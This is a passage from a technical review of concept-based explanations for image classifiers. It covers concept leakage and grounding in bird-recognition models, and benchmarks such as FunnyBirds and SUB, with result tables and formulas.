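Joint training gave higher fidelity but slightly worse concept detectors. Bento and colleagues call this task contamination, because training the model to match the teacher degrades concepts it has already learned. A user who saw only the fidelity score would prefer the jointly trained model, even though its concepts are less accurate. Route, interpret, repeat avoids this problem by training its probes before its students.

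None of these students has to resemble its teacher internally. In 2024, Atienza, Bresson and colleagues, in *Cutting the Black Box*, added a loss intended to make a student give the same answers as its teacher for the same reasons. The student's inputs are CLIP's scores for a dictionary of phrases. Its intermediate nodes combine the scores *u*ᵢ as follows:

node = Σ *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + Σ *b*ᵢⱼ min(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ) + Σ *c*ᵢⱼ max(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ)

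The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, so it acts like AND, and the maximum acts like OR. All the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. This makes the nodes easy to read, but the absence of a concept can never count in favour of a class, so the student cannot represent conditions such as "no red crown", which logic rules allow.

The alignment loss trains one network to predict the teacher's last hidden layer, *z*, from the student's nodes, *s*, and another to do the reverse:

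*L*_align = Σ ‖*s* − β(*z*)‖² + ‖*z* − α(*s*)‖²

where α and β are the two networks. Atienza and colleagues train the student with and without this loss and interpret changes in a concept's importance as signs of the teacher's biases.

Alignment rules out some bad explanations, such as a student whose nodes are unrelated to the teacher's activations. But it cannot separate concepts that always occur together. If red shoulders and reeds appear in the same photographs, a network can predict a reed feature from a shoulder feature and vice versa, so a student with the wrong concept can still have a low alignment loss.

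The results also depend heavily on the dictionary. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, the ResNet-18 teacher was 89% accurate. The student reached 91% with phrases written for these classes and 37% with common English nouns and adjectives. With 200 classes and a transformer as teacher, the student's accuracy was 21%, compared with 80% for the teacher. Atienza and colleagues attribute the poor result to phrases too coarse to separate similar classes. They did not test the method on birds, but CUB also has 200 classes, and many are more alike than the classes in their test.

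*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a student model to change its teacher, the original classifier. The method, CBM-HNMU, picks out classes that the classifier often confuses. It uses CRAFT to find relevant image regions and CLIP to score how well they match phrases, then trains a linear student on these scores to match the teacher's logits for the confused classes. The method then automatically finds concepts that count against the correct class or in favour of a wrong one, and sets their weights to zero. The original classifier learns from the corrected student, while a frozen copy supplies the targets for all other classes.

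If the concept identified by the student really causes the teacher's errors, removing it should reduce those errors more than removing a random concept. Xiong and colleagues made this comparison on CUB for two classifiers.

| Classifier | Before | Random concepts removed | Selected concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50 | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| ViT-Small, a vision transformer | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |

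The random removals are a good control because they involve the same extra training. That training accounts for much of the improvement, particularly for the transformer. The choice of concepts adds only 0.16 percentage points in each case, equivalent to about nine of the 5,794 photographs in CUB's standard test set.

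## Do bird concept scores measure the named concept?

The rules in the previous section assume that a score labelled "curved beak" measures the beak's shape. But suppose a network gives four equally common species the scores below, regardless of how the beak looks in each photograph.

| Species | Beak | Crown | "Curved beak" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Curved | Red | 0.95 |
| B | Curved | Brown | 0.85 |
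| C | Straight | Red | 0.15 |
| D | Straight | Brown | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score classifies every beak correctly. It also identifies the species, even though A and B both have curved beaks and can't be told apart by beak shape alone. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the score carries information about the class beyond what the named concept expresses. A classifier that receives the score can tell A from B, and its explanation will attribute the decision to the beak. Leakage can also make user corrections harmful. If a user confirms that B's beak is curved by setting the score to 1, the classifier receives a value closest to A's and wrongly changes its prediction from B to A.

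The score also lacks grounding, because it does not respond to the beak. Even a yes-or-no score, which has no decimals to carry extra information, can have this fault. It could match the beak's true shape in every photograph of a collection and still depend entirely on the pattern of the head.

### The first warnings

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained concept bottleneck models with only one concept each to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. A single clinical feature should not be enough to grade it well. A predictor given the feature's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the feature. Models that learned the feature and the grade together had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so their single concept score must have carried information beyond the concept. Models that learned the concept first showed no such advantage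 overall.

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heatmaps for bird concepts. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) describes a Bewick's wren whose scores for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" were almost identical, and reports that concepts with similar scores tended to have similar heatmaps. This evidence is suggestive, but Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heatmap methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

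Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the concepts "is 4" and "is 5" on handwritten digits with every four and five removed. The correct answer was always "no", so the true labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, given only the two concept scores, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, "4" and "not 4", so it retains some information about where the image lies relative to the others.

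The problem is worse when the concept list is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on three concepts, but the bottleneck included only two. Predicting the class from the true values of those two gave an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two scores also encoded the third concept.

One remedy for leakage is to pass on only yes-or-no answers, called hard concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez compared the options on CUB in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022).

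| What the species predictor receives | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, with concepts and species learned separately | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Scores, learned jointly with little weight on concepts | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, each predicted using the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The jointly trained model in the second row almost never predicts all the concepts correctly, yet it identifies the species as accurately as any other model. When Havasi and colleagues replaced concept scores with the correct values, the jointly trained models got worse and the yes-or-no models improved.

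They conclude that hard concepts resist leakage, but the last row suggests a problem that hard concepts don't solve. Its two figures are nearly equal, as one would expect if the model recognised the species and then listed its attributes. A model can do this because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels. Hard concepts can still encode the species, because eight yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 200 species and there are 112 concepts.

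### Measuring leakage in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the opening example, identifying one of four species takes 2 bits. The beak's true shape supplies 1 bit and the score supplies 2, so 1 bit has leaked.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, build two measures on this idea. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) concerns what a score reveals about the class, and interconcept leakage (ICL) concerns what it reveals about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the conditions for the two kinds of leakage as

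*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) > *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*) and *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) > *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ)

where *c*ᵢ is the true label of concept *i*, *ĉ*ᵢ is its score, *y* is the class and *I* is mutual information. In the example, a curved beak is no guide to the colour of the crown, so the two true labels share 0 bits. The "curved beak" score gives away the crown completely, so the interconcept leakage is also 1 bit.

Parisini and colleagues report that their two measures strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts, and predict it better than earlier measures do. This fits the example, where a correction did damage because it overwrote the leaked bit.

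Information is hard to estimate for scores that can take any value, so some tests use accuracy instead. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the scores, and counts any extra accuracy from the scores as leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a harsher test that shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance. One well-known type of bottleneck model, which learns without human concept labels, leaked strongly.

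All these measures compare scores with labels and ignore the image. If a score equals the label, its leakage is zero, even if the network computed the score from the wrong part of the bird. This is a serious gap on CUB, where the labels follow the species.

### What the CUB labels contain

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues investigated where the accuracy of bird concept models comes from, starting with the labels. The species-wide labels match the original per-image labels on about 82% of image-concept pairs, so for an average photograph the two differ on about 20 of the 112 concepts. Keeping only the labels the annotators felt most certain about discards nearly half of the pairs and raises the match rate only to about 84%.

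Some of the disagreement arises because a bird's pose or a branch hides the relevant part. Majority voting also erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Annotators made mistakes too, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head was visible. In nearly two-thirds of the conflicts, the annotator marked a concept as present but the species-wide label marks it as absent. Many of these may be annotators' errors, since de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that most mistakes in the original labels were of this kind.

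The audit covered a jointly trained bottleneck and a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers and shows the user a single score. The models got about 95% of the species-wide labels right. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a detector that followed the evidence in each photograph would match these labels only about 82% of the time, and that the remaining accuracy must therefore come from recognising the species.

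The argument treats the per-image labels as the truth, but they are noisy. Saralajew and colleagues trained models on per-image labels. In new photographs, these models matched about 80% of the per-image labels but 84% of the species-wide ones, so majority voting evidently removes some noise. A careful detector could do better than 82%, but it still could not detect the colour of legs that are out of sight.

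Another result supports the suspicion that these models recognise the species first. The CEM's scores for a photograph, once converted to yes or no, differed from the closest species' attribute list on only 3.9 concepts on average, while people's labels for a photograph differ from the list for its own species on about 20.

To find out how much the concepts alone reveal, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-image labels without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of test birds correctly. The bottleneck model in the audit reached 72.6% and the CEM 76.9%.

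An image model can legitimately exceed the 37.5% reference point, because it need not repeat the annotators' errors and because a graded score can hold detail that a yes-or-no label drops, such as how curved a beak is. A model with 45% accuracy might be using detail that the annotators did not record. Accuracy above 70% is a reason to examine the scores more closely, but does not by itself prove that they leak.

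### Around the scores or through them

Class information might bypass the displayed scores. To check, Saralajew and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear probe to predict the species from the model's concept scores.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own species accuracy | Accuracy recovered from its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Species-wide | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| CEM | Species-wide | 76.9% | 69.7% |
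| Bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% |

With per-image labels, a probe that predicts the class from the CEM's concept scores is 15 points less accurate than the CEM itself. A probe on the CEM's internal vectors closes the gap, so the CEM uses class information that users can't see in the scores. The bottleneck model's gaps are smaller and may be partly due to differences in how the model and the probe were trained.

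So most of the accuracy does depend on information that passes through the scores. Converting the scores to yes or no barely reduced accuracy for models trained on species-wide labels, from 69.0% to 68.5% for the bottleneck. As in Havasi and colleagues' last row, the scores still carried the information without decimals.

Saralajew and colleagues identify four routes by which class information can enter a concept score.

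1. **A wide view.** A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In the late layers of a standard network, it covers most or all of the photograph, so a "brown wing" score can draw on the head or the background.
2. **Shared features.** Standard models compute every concept score from the same list of features. A feature typical of one species can raise the scores of all that species' concepts together.
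3. **The length of the feature vector.** A score is usually ‖*w*‖ ‖*g*‖ cos θ, where *w* holds the concept's weights, *g* holds the image's features and θ is the angle between them. Only the angle shows how well the features match the concept. Suppose *w* has length 1 and the cosines for "curved beak" and "red crown" are 0.2 and 0.1. If *g* has length 5, the probabilities are 73% and 62%. If it has length 25, they are 99% and 92%, although the match is no better.
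4. **Training on the species.** In joint training, errors about the species also adjust the concept scores, whether or not the adjustment suits the concepts.

For the third route, Saralajew and colleagues compared a standard bottleneck model with one in which both vectors always had length 1. Concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They infer that vector length had carried class information.

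### Scores from small patches

In the main experiment, Saralajew and colleagues used a BagNet, a convolutional network in which each position in the final feature map depends on one small square of the image. They gave every concept its own features, fixed all vectors at length 1 and trained on the species-wide concept labels alone. A concept's score was its best match anywhere in the image, so with 33-pixel squares it came from about 2% of the area of a 224-pixel photograph. A linear probe then predicted the species from the frozen scores.

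| Network | View | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet-33, also trained on species | 33 pixels | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Limiting each score to a 33-pixel patch cut the accuracy of predicting species from the scores from 72% to 43%. Training on the species as well raised it to 55% and made the concepts much less accurate, which is hard to explain except by leakage. Contrary to what was suspected, sharing features made the species harder to predict from the scores. It also made the concepts less accurate. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to fixing the vectors' length, which prevents one feature vector from closely matching two different concepts.

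Leakage explains only part of the fall from 72% to 43%. Concept accuracy also fell, because a small patch can't show a long tail or the bird's overall shape, so some of the lost information was about the concepts themselves. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that swapping one network for another may change more than how much of the image the network sees.

They also point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference, which would suggest that the scores contain little information beyond the concepts. But this compares a BagNet trained on species-wide labels with a reference classifier trained on per-image labels. With per-image labels, the BagNet's scores gave only 25%. More importantly, a score can contain the right amount of information even when that information comes from the wrong part of the image.

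### Heads that stand in for wings

Each BagNet score comes from one patch, so an investigator can see which part of the bird the patch shows. Saralajew and colleagues used CUB's marked part positions to measure how often the patch's centre lay within about 34 pixels of the part named in the concept. They counted only cases in which the part was visible and the model had correctly detected the concept.

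| Part named in the concept | Trained on species-wide labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-wide labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts come mostly from the head. The head best identifies the species, and the species determines every concept label. The 80% in the first row is therefore not evidence of good grounding, because a detector that always chose the head would score even higher in that row.

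Per-image labels weaken the shortcut. Two cardinals can now have different labels if only one shows its wing, so the model can no longer infer every label from the bird's head. But the improvement is limited. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a brown wing and a brown back, and checked whether the patch lay closer to the correct part. It did 56.9% of the time with per-image labels and 51.9% with species-wide ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

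A CEM's features cover the whole image, so there is no patch to look up. Saralajew and colleagues therefore used a test that works on both models: they blurred the named part and measured how far the concept score fell. As controls, they blurred random areas and unrelated parts of the bird. Both models had learned from species-wide labels.

| Measure | BagNet-33 (scores from −1 to 1) | CEM (scores from 0 to 1) |
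|---|---|---|
| Fall when the named part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Excess over blurring a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Excess over blurring an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Species prediction changes | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The CEM's species prediction changed in almost a fifth of cases, but its scores hardly moved, so a reader could not have used them to explain the change. For the BagNet, by subtraction, blurring an unrelated part lowered the score by about 0.28, nearly two-thirds as much as blurring the right part. Its scores fell by 0.755 when the blur covered the head and by 0.135 for other parts, which agrees with the localisation test.

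Two things could make the CEM look worse than it is. A probability near 1 can hide a large change in the underlying logit, since a fall from 8 to 4 lowers the probability by only 0.018. Blurring also leaves a red wing more or less red. Neither would easily explain why blurring the named part mattered no more than blurring an unrelated one. Saralajew and colleagues also cite earlier tests with similar results. In one, by Naveen Raman and colleagues, masking a region changed the concept accuracy of a CEM and a similar model by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the region was relevant to the concept.

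### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong aim when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it nearly always is. If no listed concept distinguishes two sparrows, a model that uses only those concepts cannot distinguish them either.

A bottleneck model using only 22 CUB concepts identified the species of 47.6% of birds. It learned concepts and species separately, so its concept scores leaked little information about species beyond the concepts themselves. A hybrid model that used 500 unlabelled activations alongside the 22 concept scores identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.94.

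Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out about the class, and if the information about each concept stays in the component that a correction changes. The leakage in the "curved beak" score from the opening example is not benign, because one number encodes both the beak and the species, so correcting the beak erases the species information.

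To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the model's species errors after every concept has its true value:

*L*_int = E[ℓ(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*)]

Here *g* turns the image *x* into concept representations, *C* := *c* replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, *f* predicts the species, and ℓ compares the prediction with the true species *y*. Large hybrids trained with this loss become more accurate as a user supplies more concepts, while those trained without it barely respond to corrections.

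The hybrid also seemed to use the concepts appropriately. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the hybrid's five most heavily weighted inputs with those of the bottleneck model that leaked little. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two such bottleneck models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence against the claim that leaky models can't accept corrections, but the concept scores still don't fully explain the model's decisions. The hybrid is right about at least a quarter of the birds that the other model gets wrong, probably because of the 500 unlabelled activations. Many small weights can together outweigh five large ones, much as a post-hoc bottleneck's residual can outweigh its concepts. AUROC, corrections and weights also don't test whether a score responds to the right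 part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but ask researchers to find its source before crediting the concepts for the accuracy.

### Leaky scores in a distilled student

Suppose a classifier tells species A from species B by the head, and an engineer distils it into a student model that uses the scores in the opening table. The student learns that a "curved beak" score above 0.9 means A and one between 0.5 and 0.9 means B, and its predictions match the classifier's on every photograph. A reader would conclude that the classifier uses how strongly the beak curves, when it doesn't use the beak.

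Saralajew and colleagues audited models trained on labels, not students distilled from a classifier, so it is an inference that distilled rules go wrong in this way. But the probes used in distillation could fail for the same reasons. Ghosh and colleagues' probes, for example, all take the same features as input, and those features cover the whole image and were shaped by training on the species.

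Fidelity cannot show that a score fails to measure its named concept, and altering the photograph may not show it either. If an investigator blurs the head, the "curved beak" score falls and both the classifier's and the student's answers change. The student would be following what the classifier uses, but the score would have the wrong name. Converting the scores to yes or no would stop the student from distinguishing 0.95 from 0.85, but the student could still recognise a species from its full list of 112 yes-or-no values.

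An investigator could instead replace the scores with people's labels for the same photographs and measure how much fidelity drops, although errors in those labels would also lower it. A more direct check is to test each score separately by changing the beak while keeping the head the same, then doing the reverse. It is hard to change only one of them in a photograph of a real bird.

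## Synthetic birds: checking explanations against known parts

Researchers can change a bird's beak in a computer-generated scene and keep everything else the same. They can't do this with photographs, so they have no ground truth for checking explanations of classifiers trained on them. For example, CUB's labels list a cardinal's crest and red plumage, but not which of the two a network used to recognise the bird.

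The usual substitute is to hide pixels and see how far the class score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored more than 15 heatmap methods this way, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their ranking depended heavily on what replaced the hidden pixels, such as noise, a single colour or a local average. As with concept deletion, the score may also fall partly because the altered image is unlike the training images.

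### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid the problem by generating their own images of birds. Their program adds a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings to a plain body. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 at random as species. The program also varies the viewpoint and lighting and scatters objects in the background. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

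To measure how much a network relies on the beak, the investigator has the program redraw the scene without it and runs the network again. The fall in the logit is the beak's effect. The new image has no hole or blur, but a missing beak could still disrupt the output of a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed up to five parts at random from half of the training images. An incomplete bird may fit several species, and training counts all of them as correct.

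### Turning explanations into part scores

To compare different kinds of explanation, the benchmark converts each one into importance scores for the bird's parts. For a heatmap, it adds up the values inside each part's outline, which it widens slightly to include the edges. For ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares patches with prototypes, it fills a box around each prototype's matching patch with the prototype's score multiplied by its weight for the class, then adds up the values inside each part's outline.

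The benchmark also needs a plain list of important parts. For heatmaps, a part is on the list if it has more than a set percentage of the heatmap's total. This percentage is the one that best balances listing too few parts against listing too many.

The measure called single deletion compares the order of the parts in the explanation with the order of their actual effects. Suppose a network gives a complete bird a logit of 12 for its species, with these invented results:

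| Part | Logit without it | Fall | Rank by fall | Share of heatmap | Rank in heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 7 | 5 | 1 | 30% | 2 |
| Wings | 9 | 3 | 2 | 40% | 1 |
| Tail | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15% | 3 |
| Feet | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5% | 5 |
| Eyes | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 10% | 4 |

Four parts are one place out, so the squared differences between the ranks add up to 4. Spearman's rank correlation for five items is

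ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8

and the single-deletion score is (1 + ρ)/2, or 0.9. The benchmark averages this over the test images. A perfect order scores 1, a reversed one 0, and random orders average 0.5.

There are five other measures of explanation quality.

| Measure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | The explanation lists enough parts to identify the species |
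| Preservation check | The network gives the same answer when only the listed parts remain |
| Deletion check | The answer changes when the listed parts disappear |
| Distractibility | The explanation omits anything whose removal costs less than 5% of the logit |
| Target sensitivity | When asked about two other species, the explanation gives more weight to the parts the bird shares with each |

In the example, removing the eyes lowers the network's output by 0.5, less than 5% of 12, so an explanation that lists the eyes is marked down for distractibility.

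An incorrect explanation can easily pass the first two checks. If a species can be recognised either by its beak and wings or by its tail and feet, an explanation that lists the beak and wings passes both, even for a network that mostly uses the tail and feet. The deletion check would reveal the mistake, because the network would still recognise the bird from its tail and feet after the beak and wings were removed.

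Hesse and colleagues combine the first four measures into a completeness score, in which distractibility counts for half. They measure correctness with the single-deletion score and contrastivity with target sensitivity.

### What the first round of tests found

The study covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Eighteen came from applying six general methods to a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The other six came from two methods made for transformers and four networks designed to be easier to explain. None of the methods names concepts as TCAV and CRAFT do. ProtoPNet is the only part-based one, and the others produce heatmaps or highlighted regions that the benchmark then divides among the parts.

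| Network and method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, its own heatmap | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16, Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| B-cos network, its own heatmap | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
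| Transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, did best of the general methods across the three networks, as earlier work would suggest. Ignoring the signs of its values lowered its mean score on all three networks, although tests on pixels had suggested this would improve it. The ranking of methods also varied between networks. Grad-CAM scored higher than RISE, a method that hides random regions of the image, on both convolutional networks but lower on the transformer.

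Networks built to be interpretable had mixed results. BagNet came first, perhaps because it adds up evidence from small patches, which a heatmap can describe almost exactly. The B-cos network beat Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50 by only 0.01, and retraining the same network can change the mean by up to 0.039.

Correctness was the weak point in every case. On the ResNet-50, the general methods that produce graded scores got between 0.53 and 0.59, while a random order would get 0.5. These methods could often identify the parts that mattered, but they were close to useless for determining which mattered most.

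LIME marks regions only as important or unimportant, so it has no graded scores to test and gets 0 for correctness and contrastivity. These zeros lower its mean to about 0.3. Hesse and colleagues doubt that one number can rank explanation methods, and advise caution when comparing explanations of different types.

### An error in the marking

ProtoPNet scored 0.24 for correctness, far below 0.5, so its explanations tended to put the parts in reverse order. Hesse and colleagues attributed the model's poor results to badly placed patches and to similarities that make no sense to people.

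Much of ProtoPNet's low score came from a bug. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) reports a critical error in the published ProtoPNet code. Correcting it raised single deletion from 0.24 to 0.75 and target sensitivity from 0.46 to 0.56. Under the benchmark's formula, the mean rises from 0.48 to about 0.69, level with Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50. The heatmap results look sounder, since *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) reproduced the published single-deletion scores for RISE to within 0.005 on all three networks.

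Opłatek and colleagues also object to the boxes. ProtoPNet computes a map of how well each position matches a prototype, and a box drawn around the match can cover nearly the whole bird. When they used the maps instead, the single deletion score rose further, to 0.83, higher than any score in the original study. Scores on the three checks that reward listing enough parts all fell, because the oversized boxes had raised them by including almost every part. The scores can therefore depend as much on how the benchmark converts an explanation into a list of parts as on the explanation itself.

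In a separate check of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched to prototypes, only 51% touched the same part of the bird as the prototype did, and 26.3% touched no part at all. This still counts against ProtoPNet, but it is mainly evidence about plausibility, because the network might really treat a beak and a wing as similar even though a person would not.

### Later results on FunnyBirds

*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) tested newer prototype models. PIP-Net's prototypes were very consistent, each usually landing on the same part, but the model scored 0 for target sensitivity. The paper concludes that PIP-Net's prototypes often miss the features that separate the species. The target sensitivity formula may exaggerate this, because an explanation that is identical for both species also scores 0, not 0.5. The paper's own model, ProtoFM, had a mean of 0.92, higher than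 all 24 of the original combinations, although its prototypes were less consistent than PIP-Net's.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, also used the benchmark to test a method based on concept directions. The method computes a CAV for each concept and combines it with a heatmap of what influenced the class. On the benchmark's ResNet-50, it scored 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrastivity, ahead of the five heatmap methods they compared it with. They did not include Integrated Gradients, whose mean score in the original study, 0.81, is slightly higher than their method's mean.

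ConEx normally finds its own concepts, but here Elisha and colleagues supplied the five true parts. The result is evidence that ConEx can weigh the right concepts, but not that it would find them. Concept-based methods in general are hard to score on FunnyBirds. For example, someone would first have to match CRAFT's concepts to parts, and a concept such as "yellow" might belong to several.

### Replacing one attribute

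FunnyBirds requires networks trained on its own birds, so it can't test concept models trained on CUB. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests these models with realistic generated images in which a known species has one wrong attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

Image generators have trouble producing birds with such altered parts. FLUX, for example, tends to draw an ordinary blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the yellow-crowned blue jay and one of a bird that could naturally have a yellow crown. At each step, they average the model's predictions for the two images wherever these nearly agree. They relax this coupling as the images take shape, and keep only the blue jay image at the end.

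They made 500 images for each pairing of species and attribute, used a vision-language model to discard those without the intended attribute, and kept the 50 it was most confident about. People then checked samples and removed unreliable attributes and pairings. This left 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 pairings, with 38,400 images in total.

The concept models could be tested on the 17 attributes that are also in CUB's usual list of 112. Except where marked in the table, the models had learned from species-wide labels.

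| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute correctly marked absent | Accuracy on the same attributes in CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, concepts and species learned separately | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck, learned jointly | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Bottleneck, separate, per-image labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| A separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 78.3% |
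| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

The drop from 95.9% to 40.8% is not quite a like-for-like comparison, because the CUB figure includes attributes that a model correctly calls absent, while the first column counts only attributes that are present. The separate networks, for example, scored 78.3% on CUB by answering "absent" almost every time.

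The first two columns of the top row show that the bottleneck reported the new attribute in 40.8% of images and the old one, which had been removed, in 48.4%. If a blue jay was given a yellow crown, for example, the model was more likely to report a blue crown than a yellow one. This fits the suspicion from the audit of CUB models that they identify the species first and then report the attributes it usually has.

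The CEM looks much better, but it may have been poorly trained, because its accuracy on CUB was no higher than that of the networks that nearly always answered "absent". *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested a CEM with 96% concept accuracy on CUB. That CEM detected only 32.6% of the new attributes and still reported 47.7% of the old ones. Detection rates across the paper's six concept models ranged from 28% to 34%.

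Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar vision-language models, which had to choose one option from each group of attributes, such as crown colours. The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The models picked the old attribute two to three times as often as they would have by guessing.

Errors in the generated images explain only a little of the models' failure. Bader and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that every image is correct, but people agreed with the intended attribute 94% of the time. The filtering should even have helped the models, since it kept the images in which the attribute was easiest to recognise. A stronger objection is that the images' unfamiliar style may have caused the failure. The 33 species are ones that an existing CUB classifier always recognised in generated images,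 so the style does not hide the species, but it might still disturb concept scores. Running the concept models on generated birds with no attribute replaced would show whether it does.

SUB checks only whether a concept score follows what is in the image. FunnyBirds comes closer to testing whether the species decision uses that score.

An alternative to SUB, which needs no heatmaps, is to draw a heatmap for each concept score and measure how much of it falls on the correct part. Alshami and colleagues did this for the same six models on CUB photographs. The average share was 26% to 40% with Grad-CAM and 53% to 68% with a variant called Guided Grad-CAM, so how well grounded a model appeared depended on the choice of heatmap method.

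### Marking against a field guide

Expert knowledge can also provide ground truth for real photographs. For *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) chose five CUB species that are easy to confuse, two waxwings and three sparrows, and looked up their field marks on the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's website. They outlined every visible field mark, such as the cedar waxwing's yellow belly, in 300 photographs. An explanation scores well if each outline overlaps closely with one of its heatmaps.

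Their method, DCNE, starts with the 300 most relevant units of a trained network, draws a heatmap for each, and uses non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the 300 heatmaps to ten. These ten matched the field marks almost as well as all 300 did, and much better than the heatmaps of the ten most relevant units. This result is useful for someone who wants a short explanation in a birdwatcher's terms.

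Agreement with experts measures whether the explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful, because the answer key describes the birds and was written without reference to the network. In the blackbird example, the faithful explanation would score zero because reeds are not a field mark. Kondapaneni and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees that networks use the same concepts as people.

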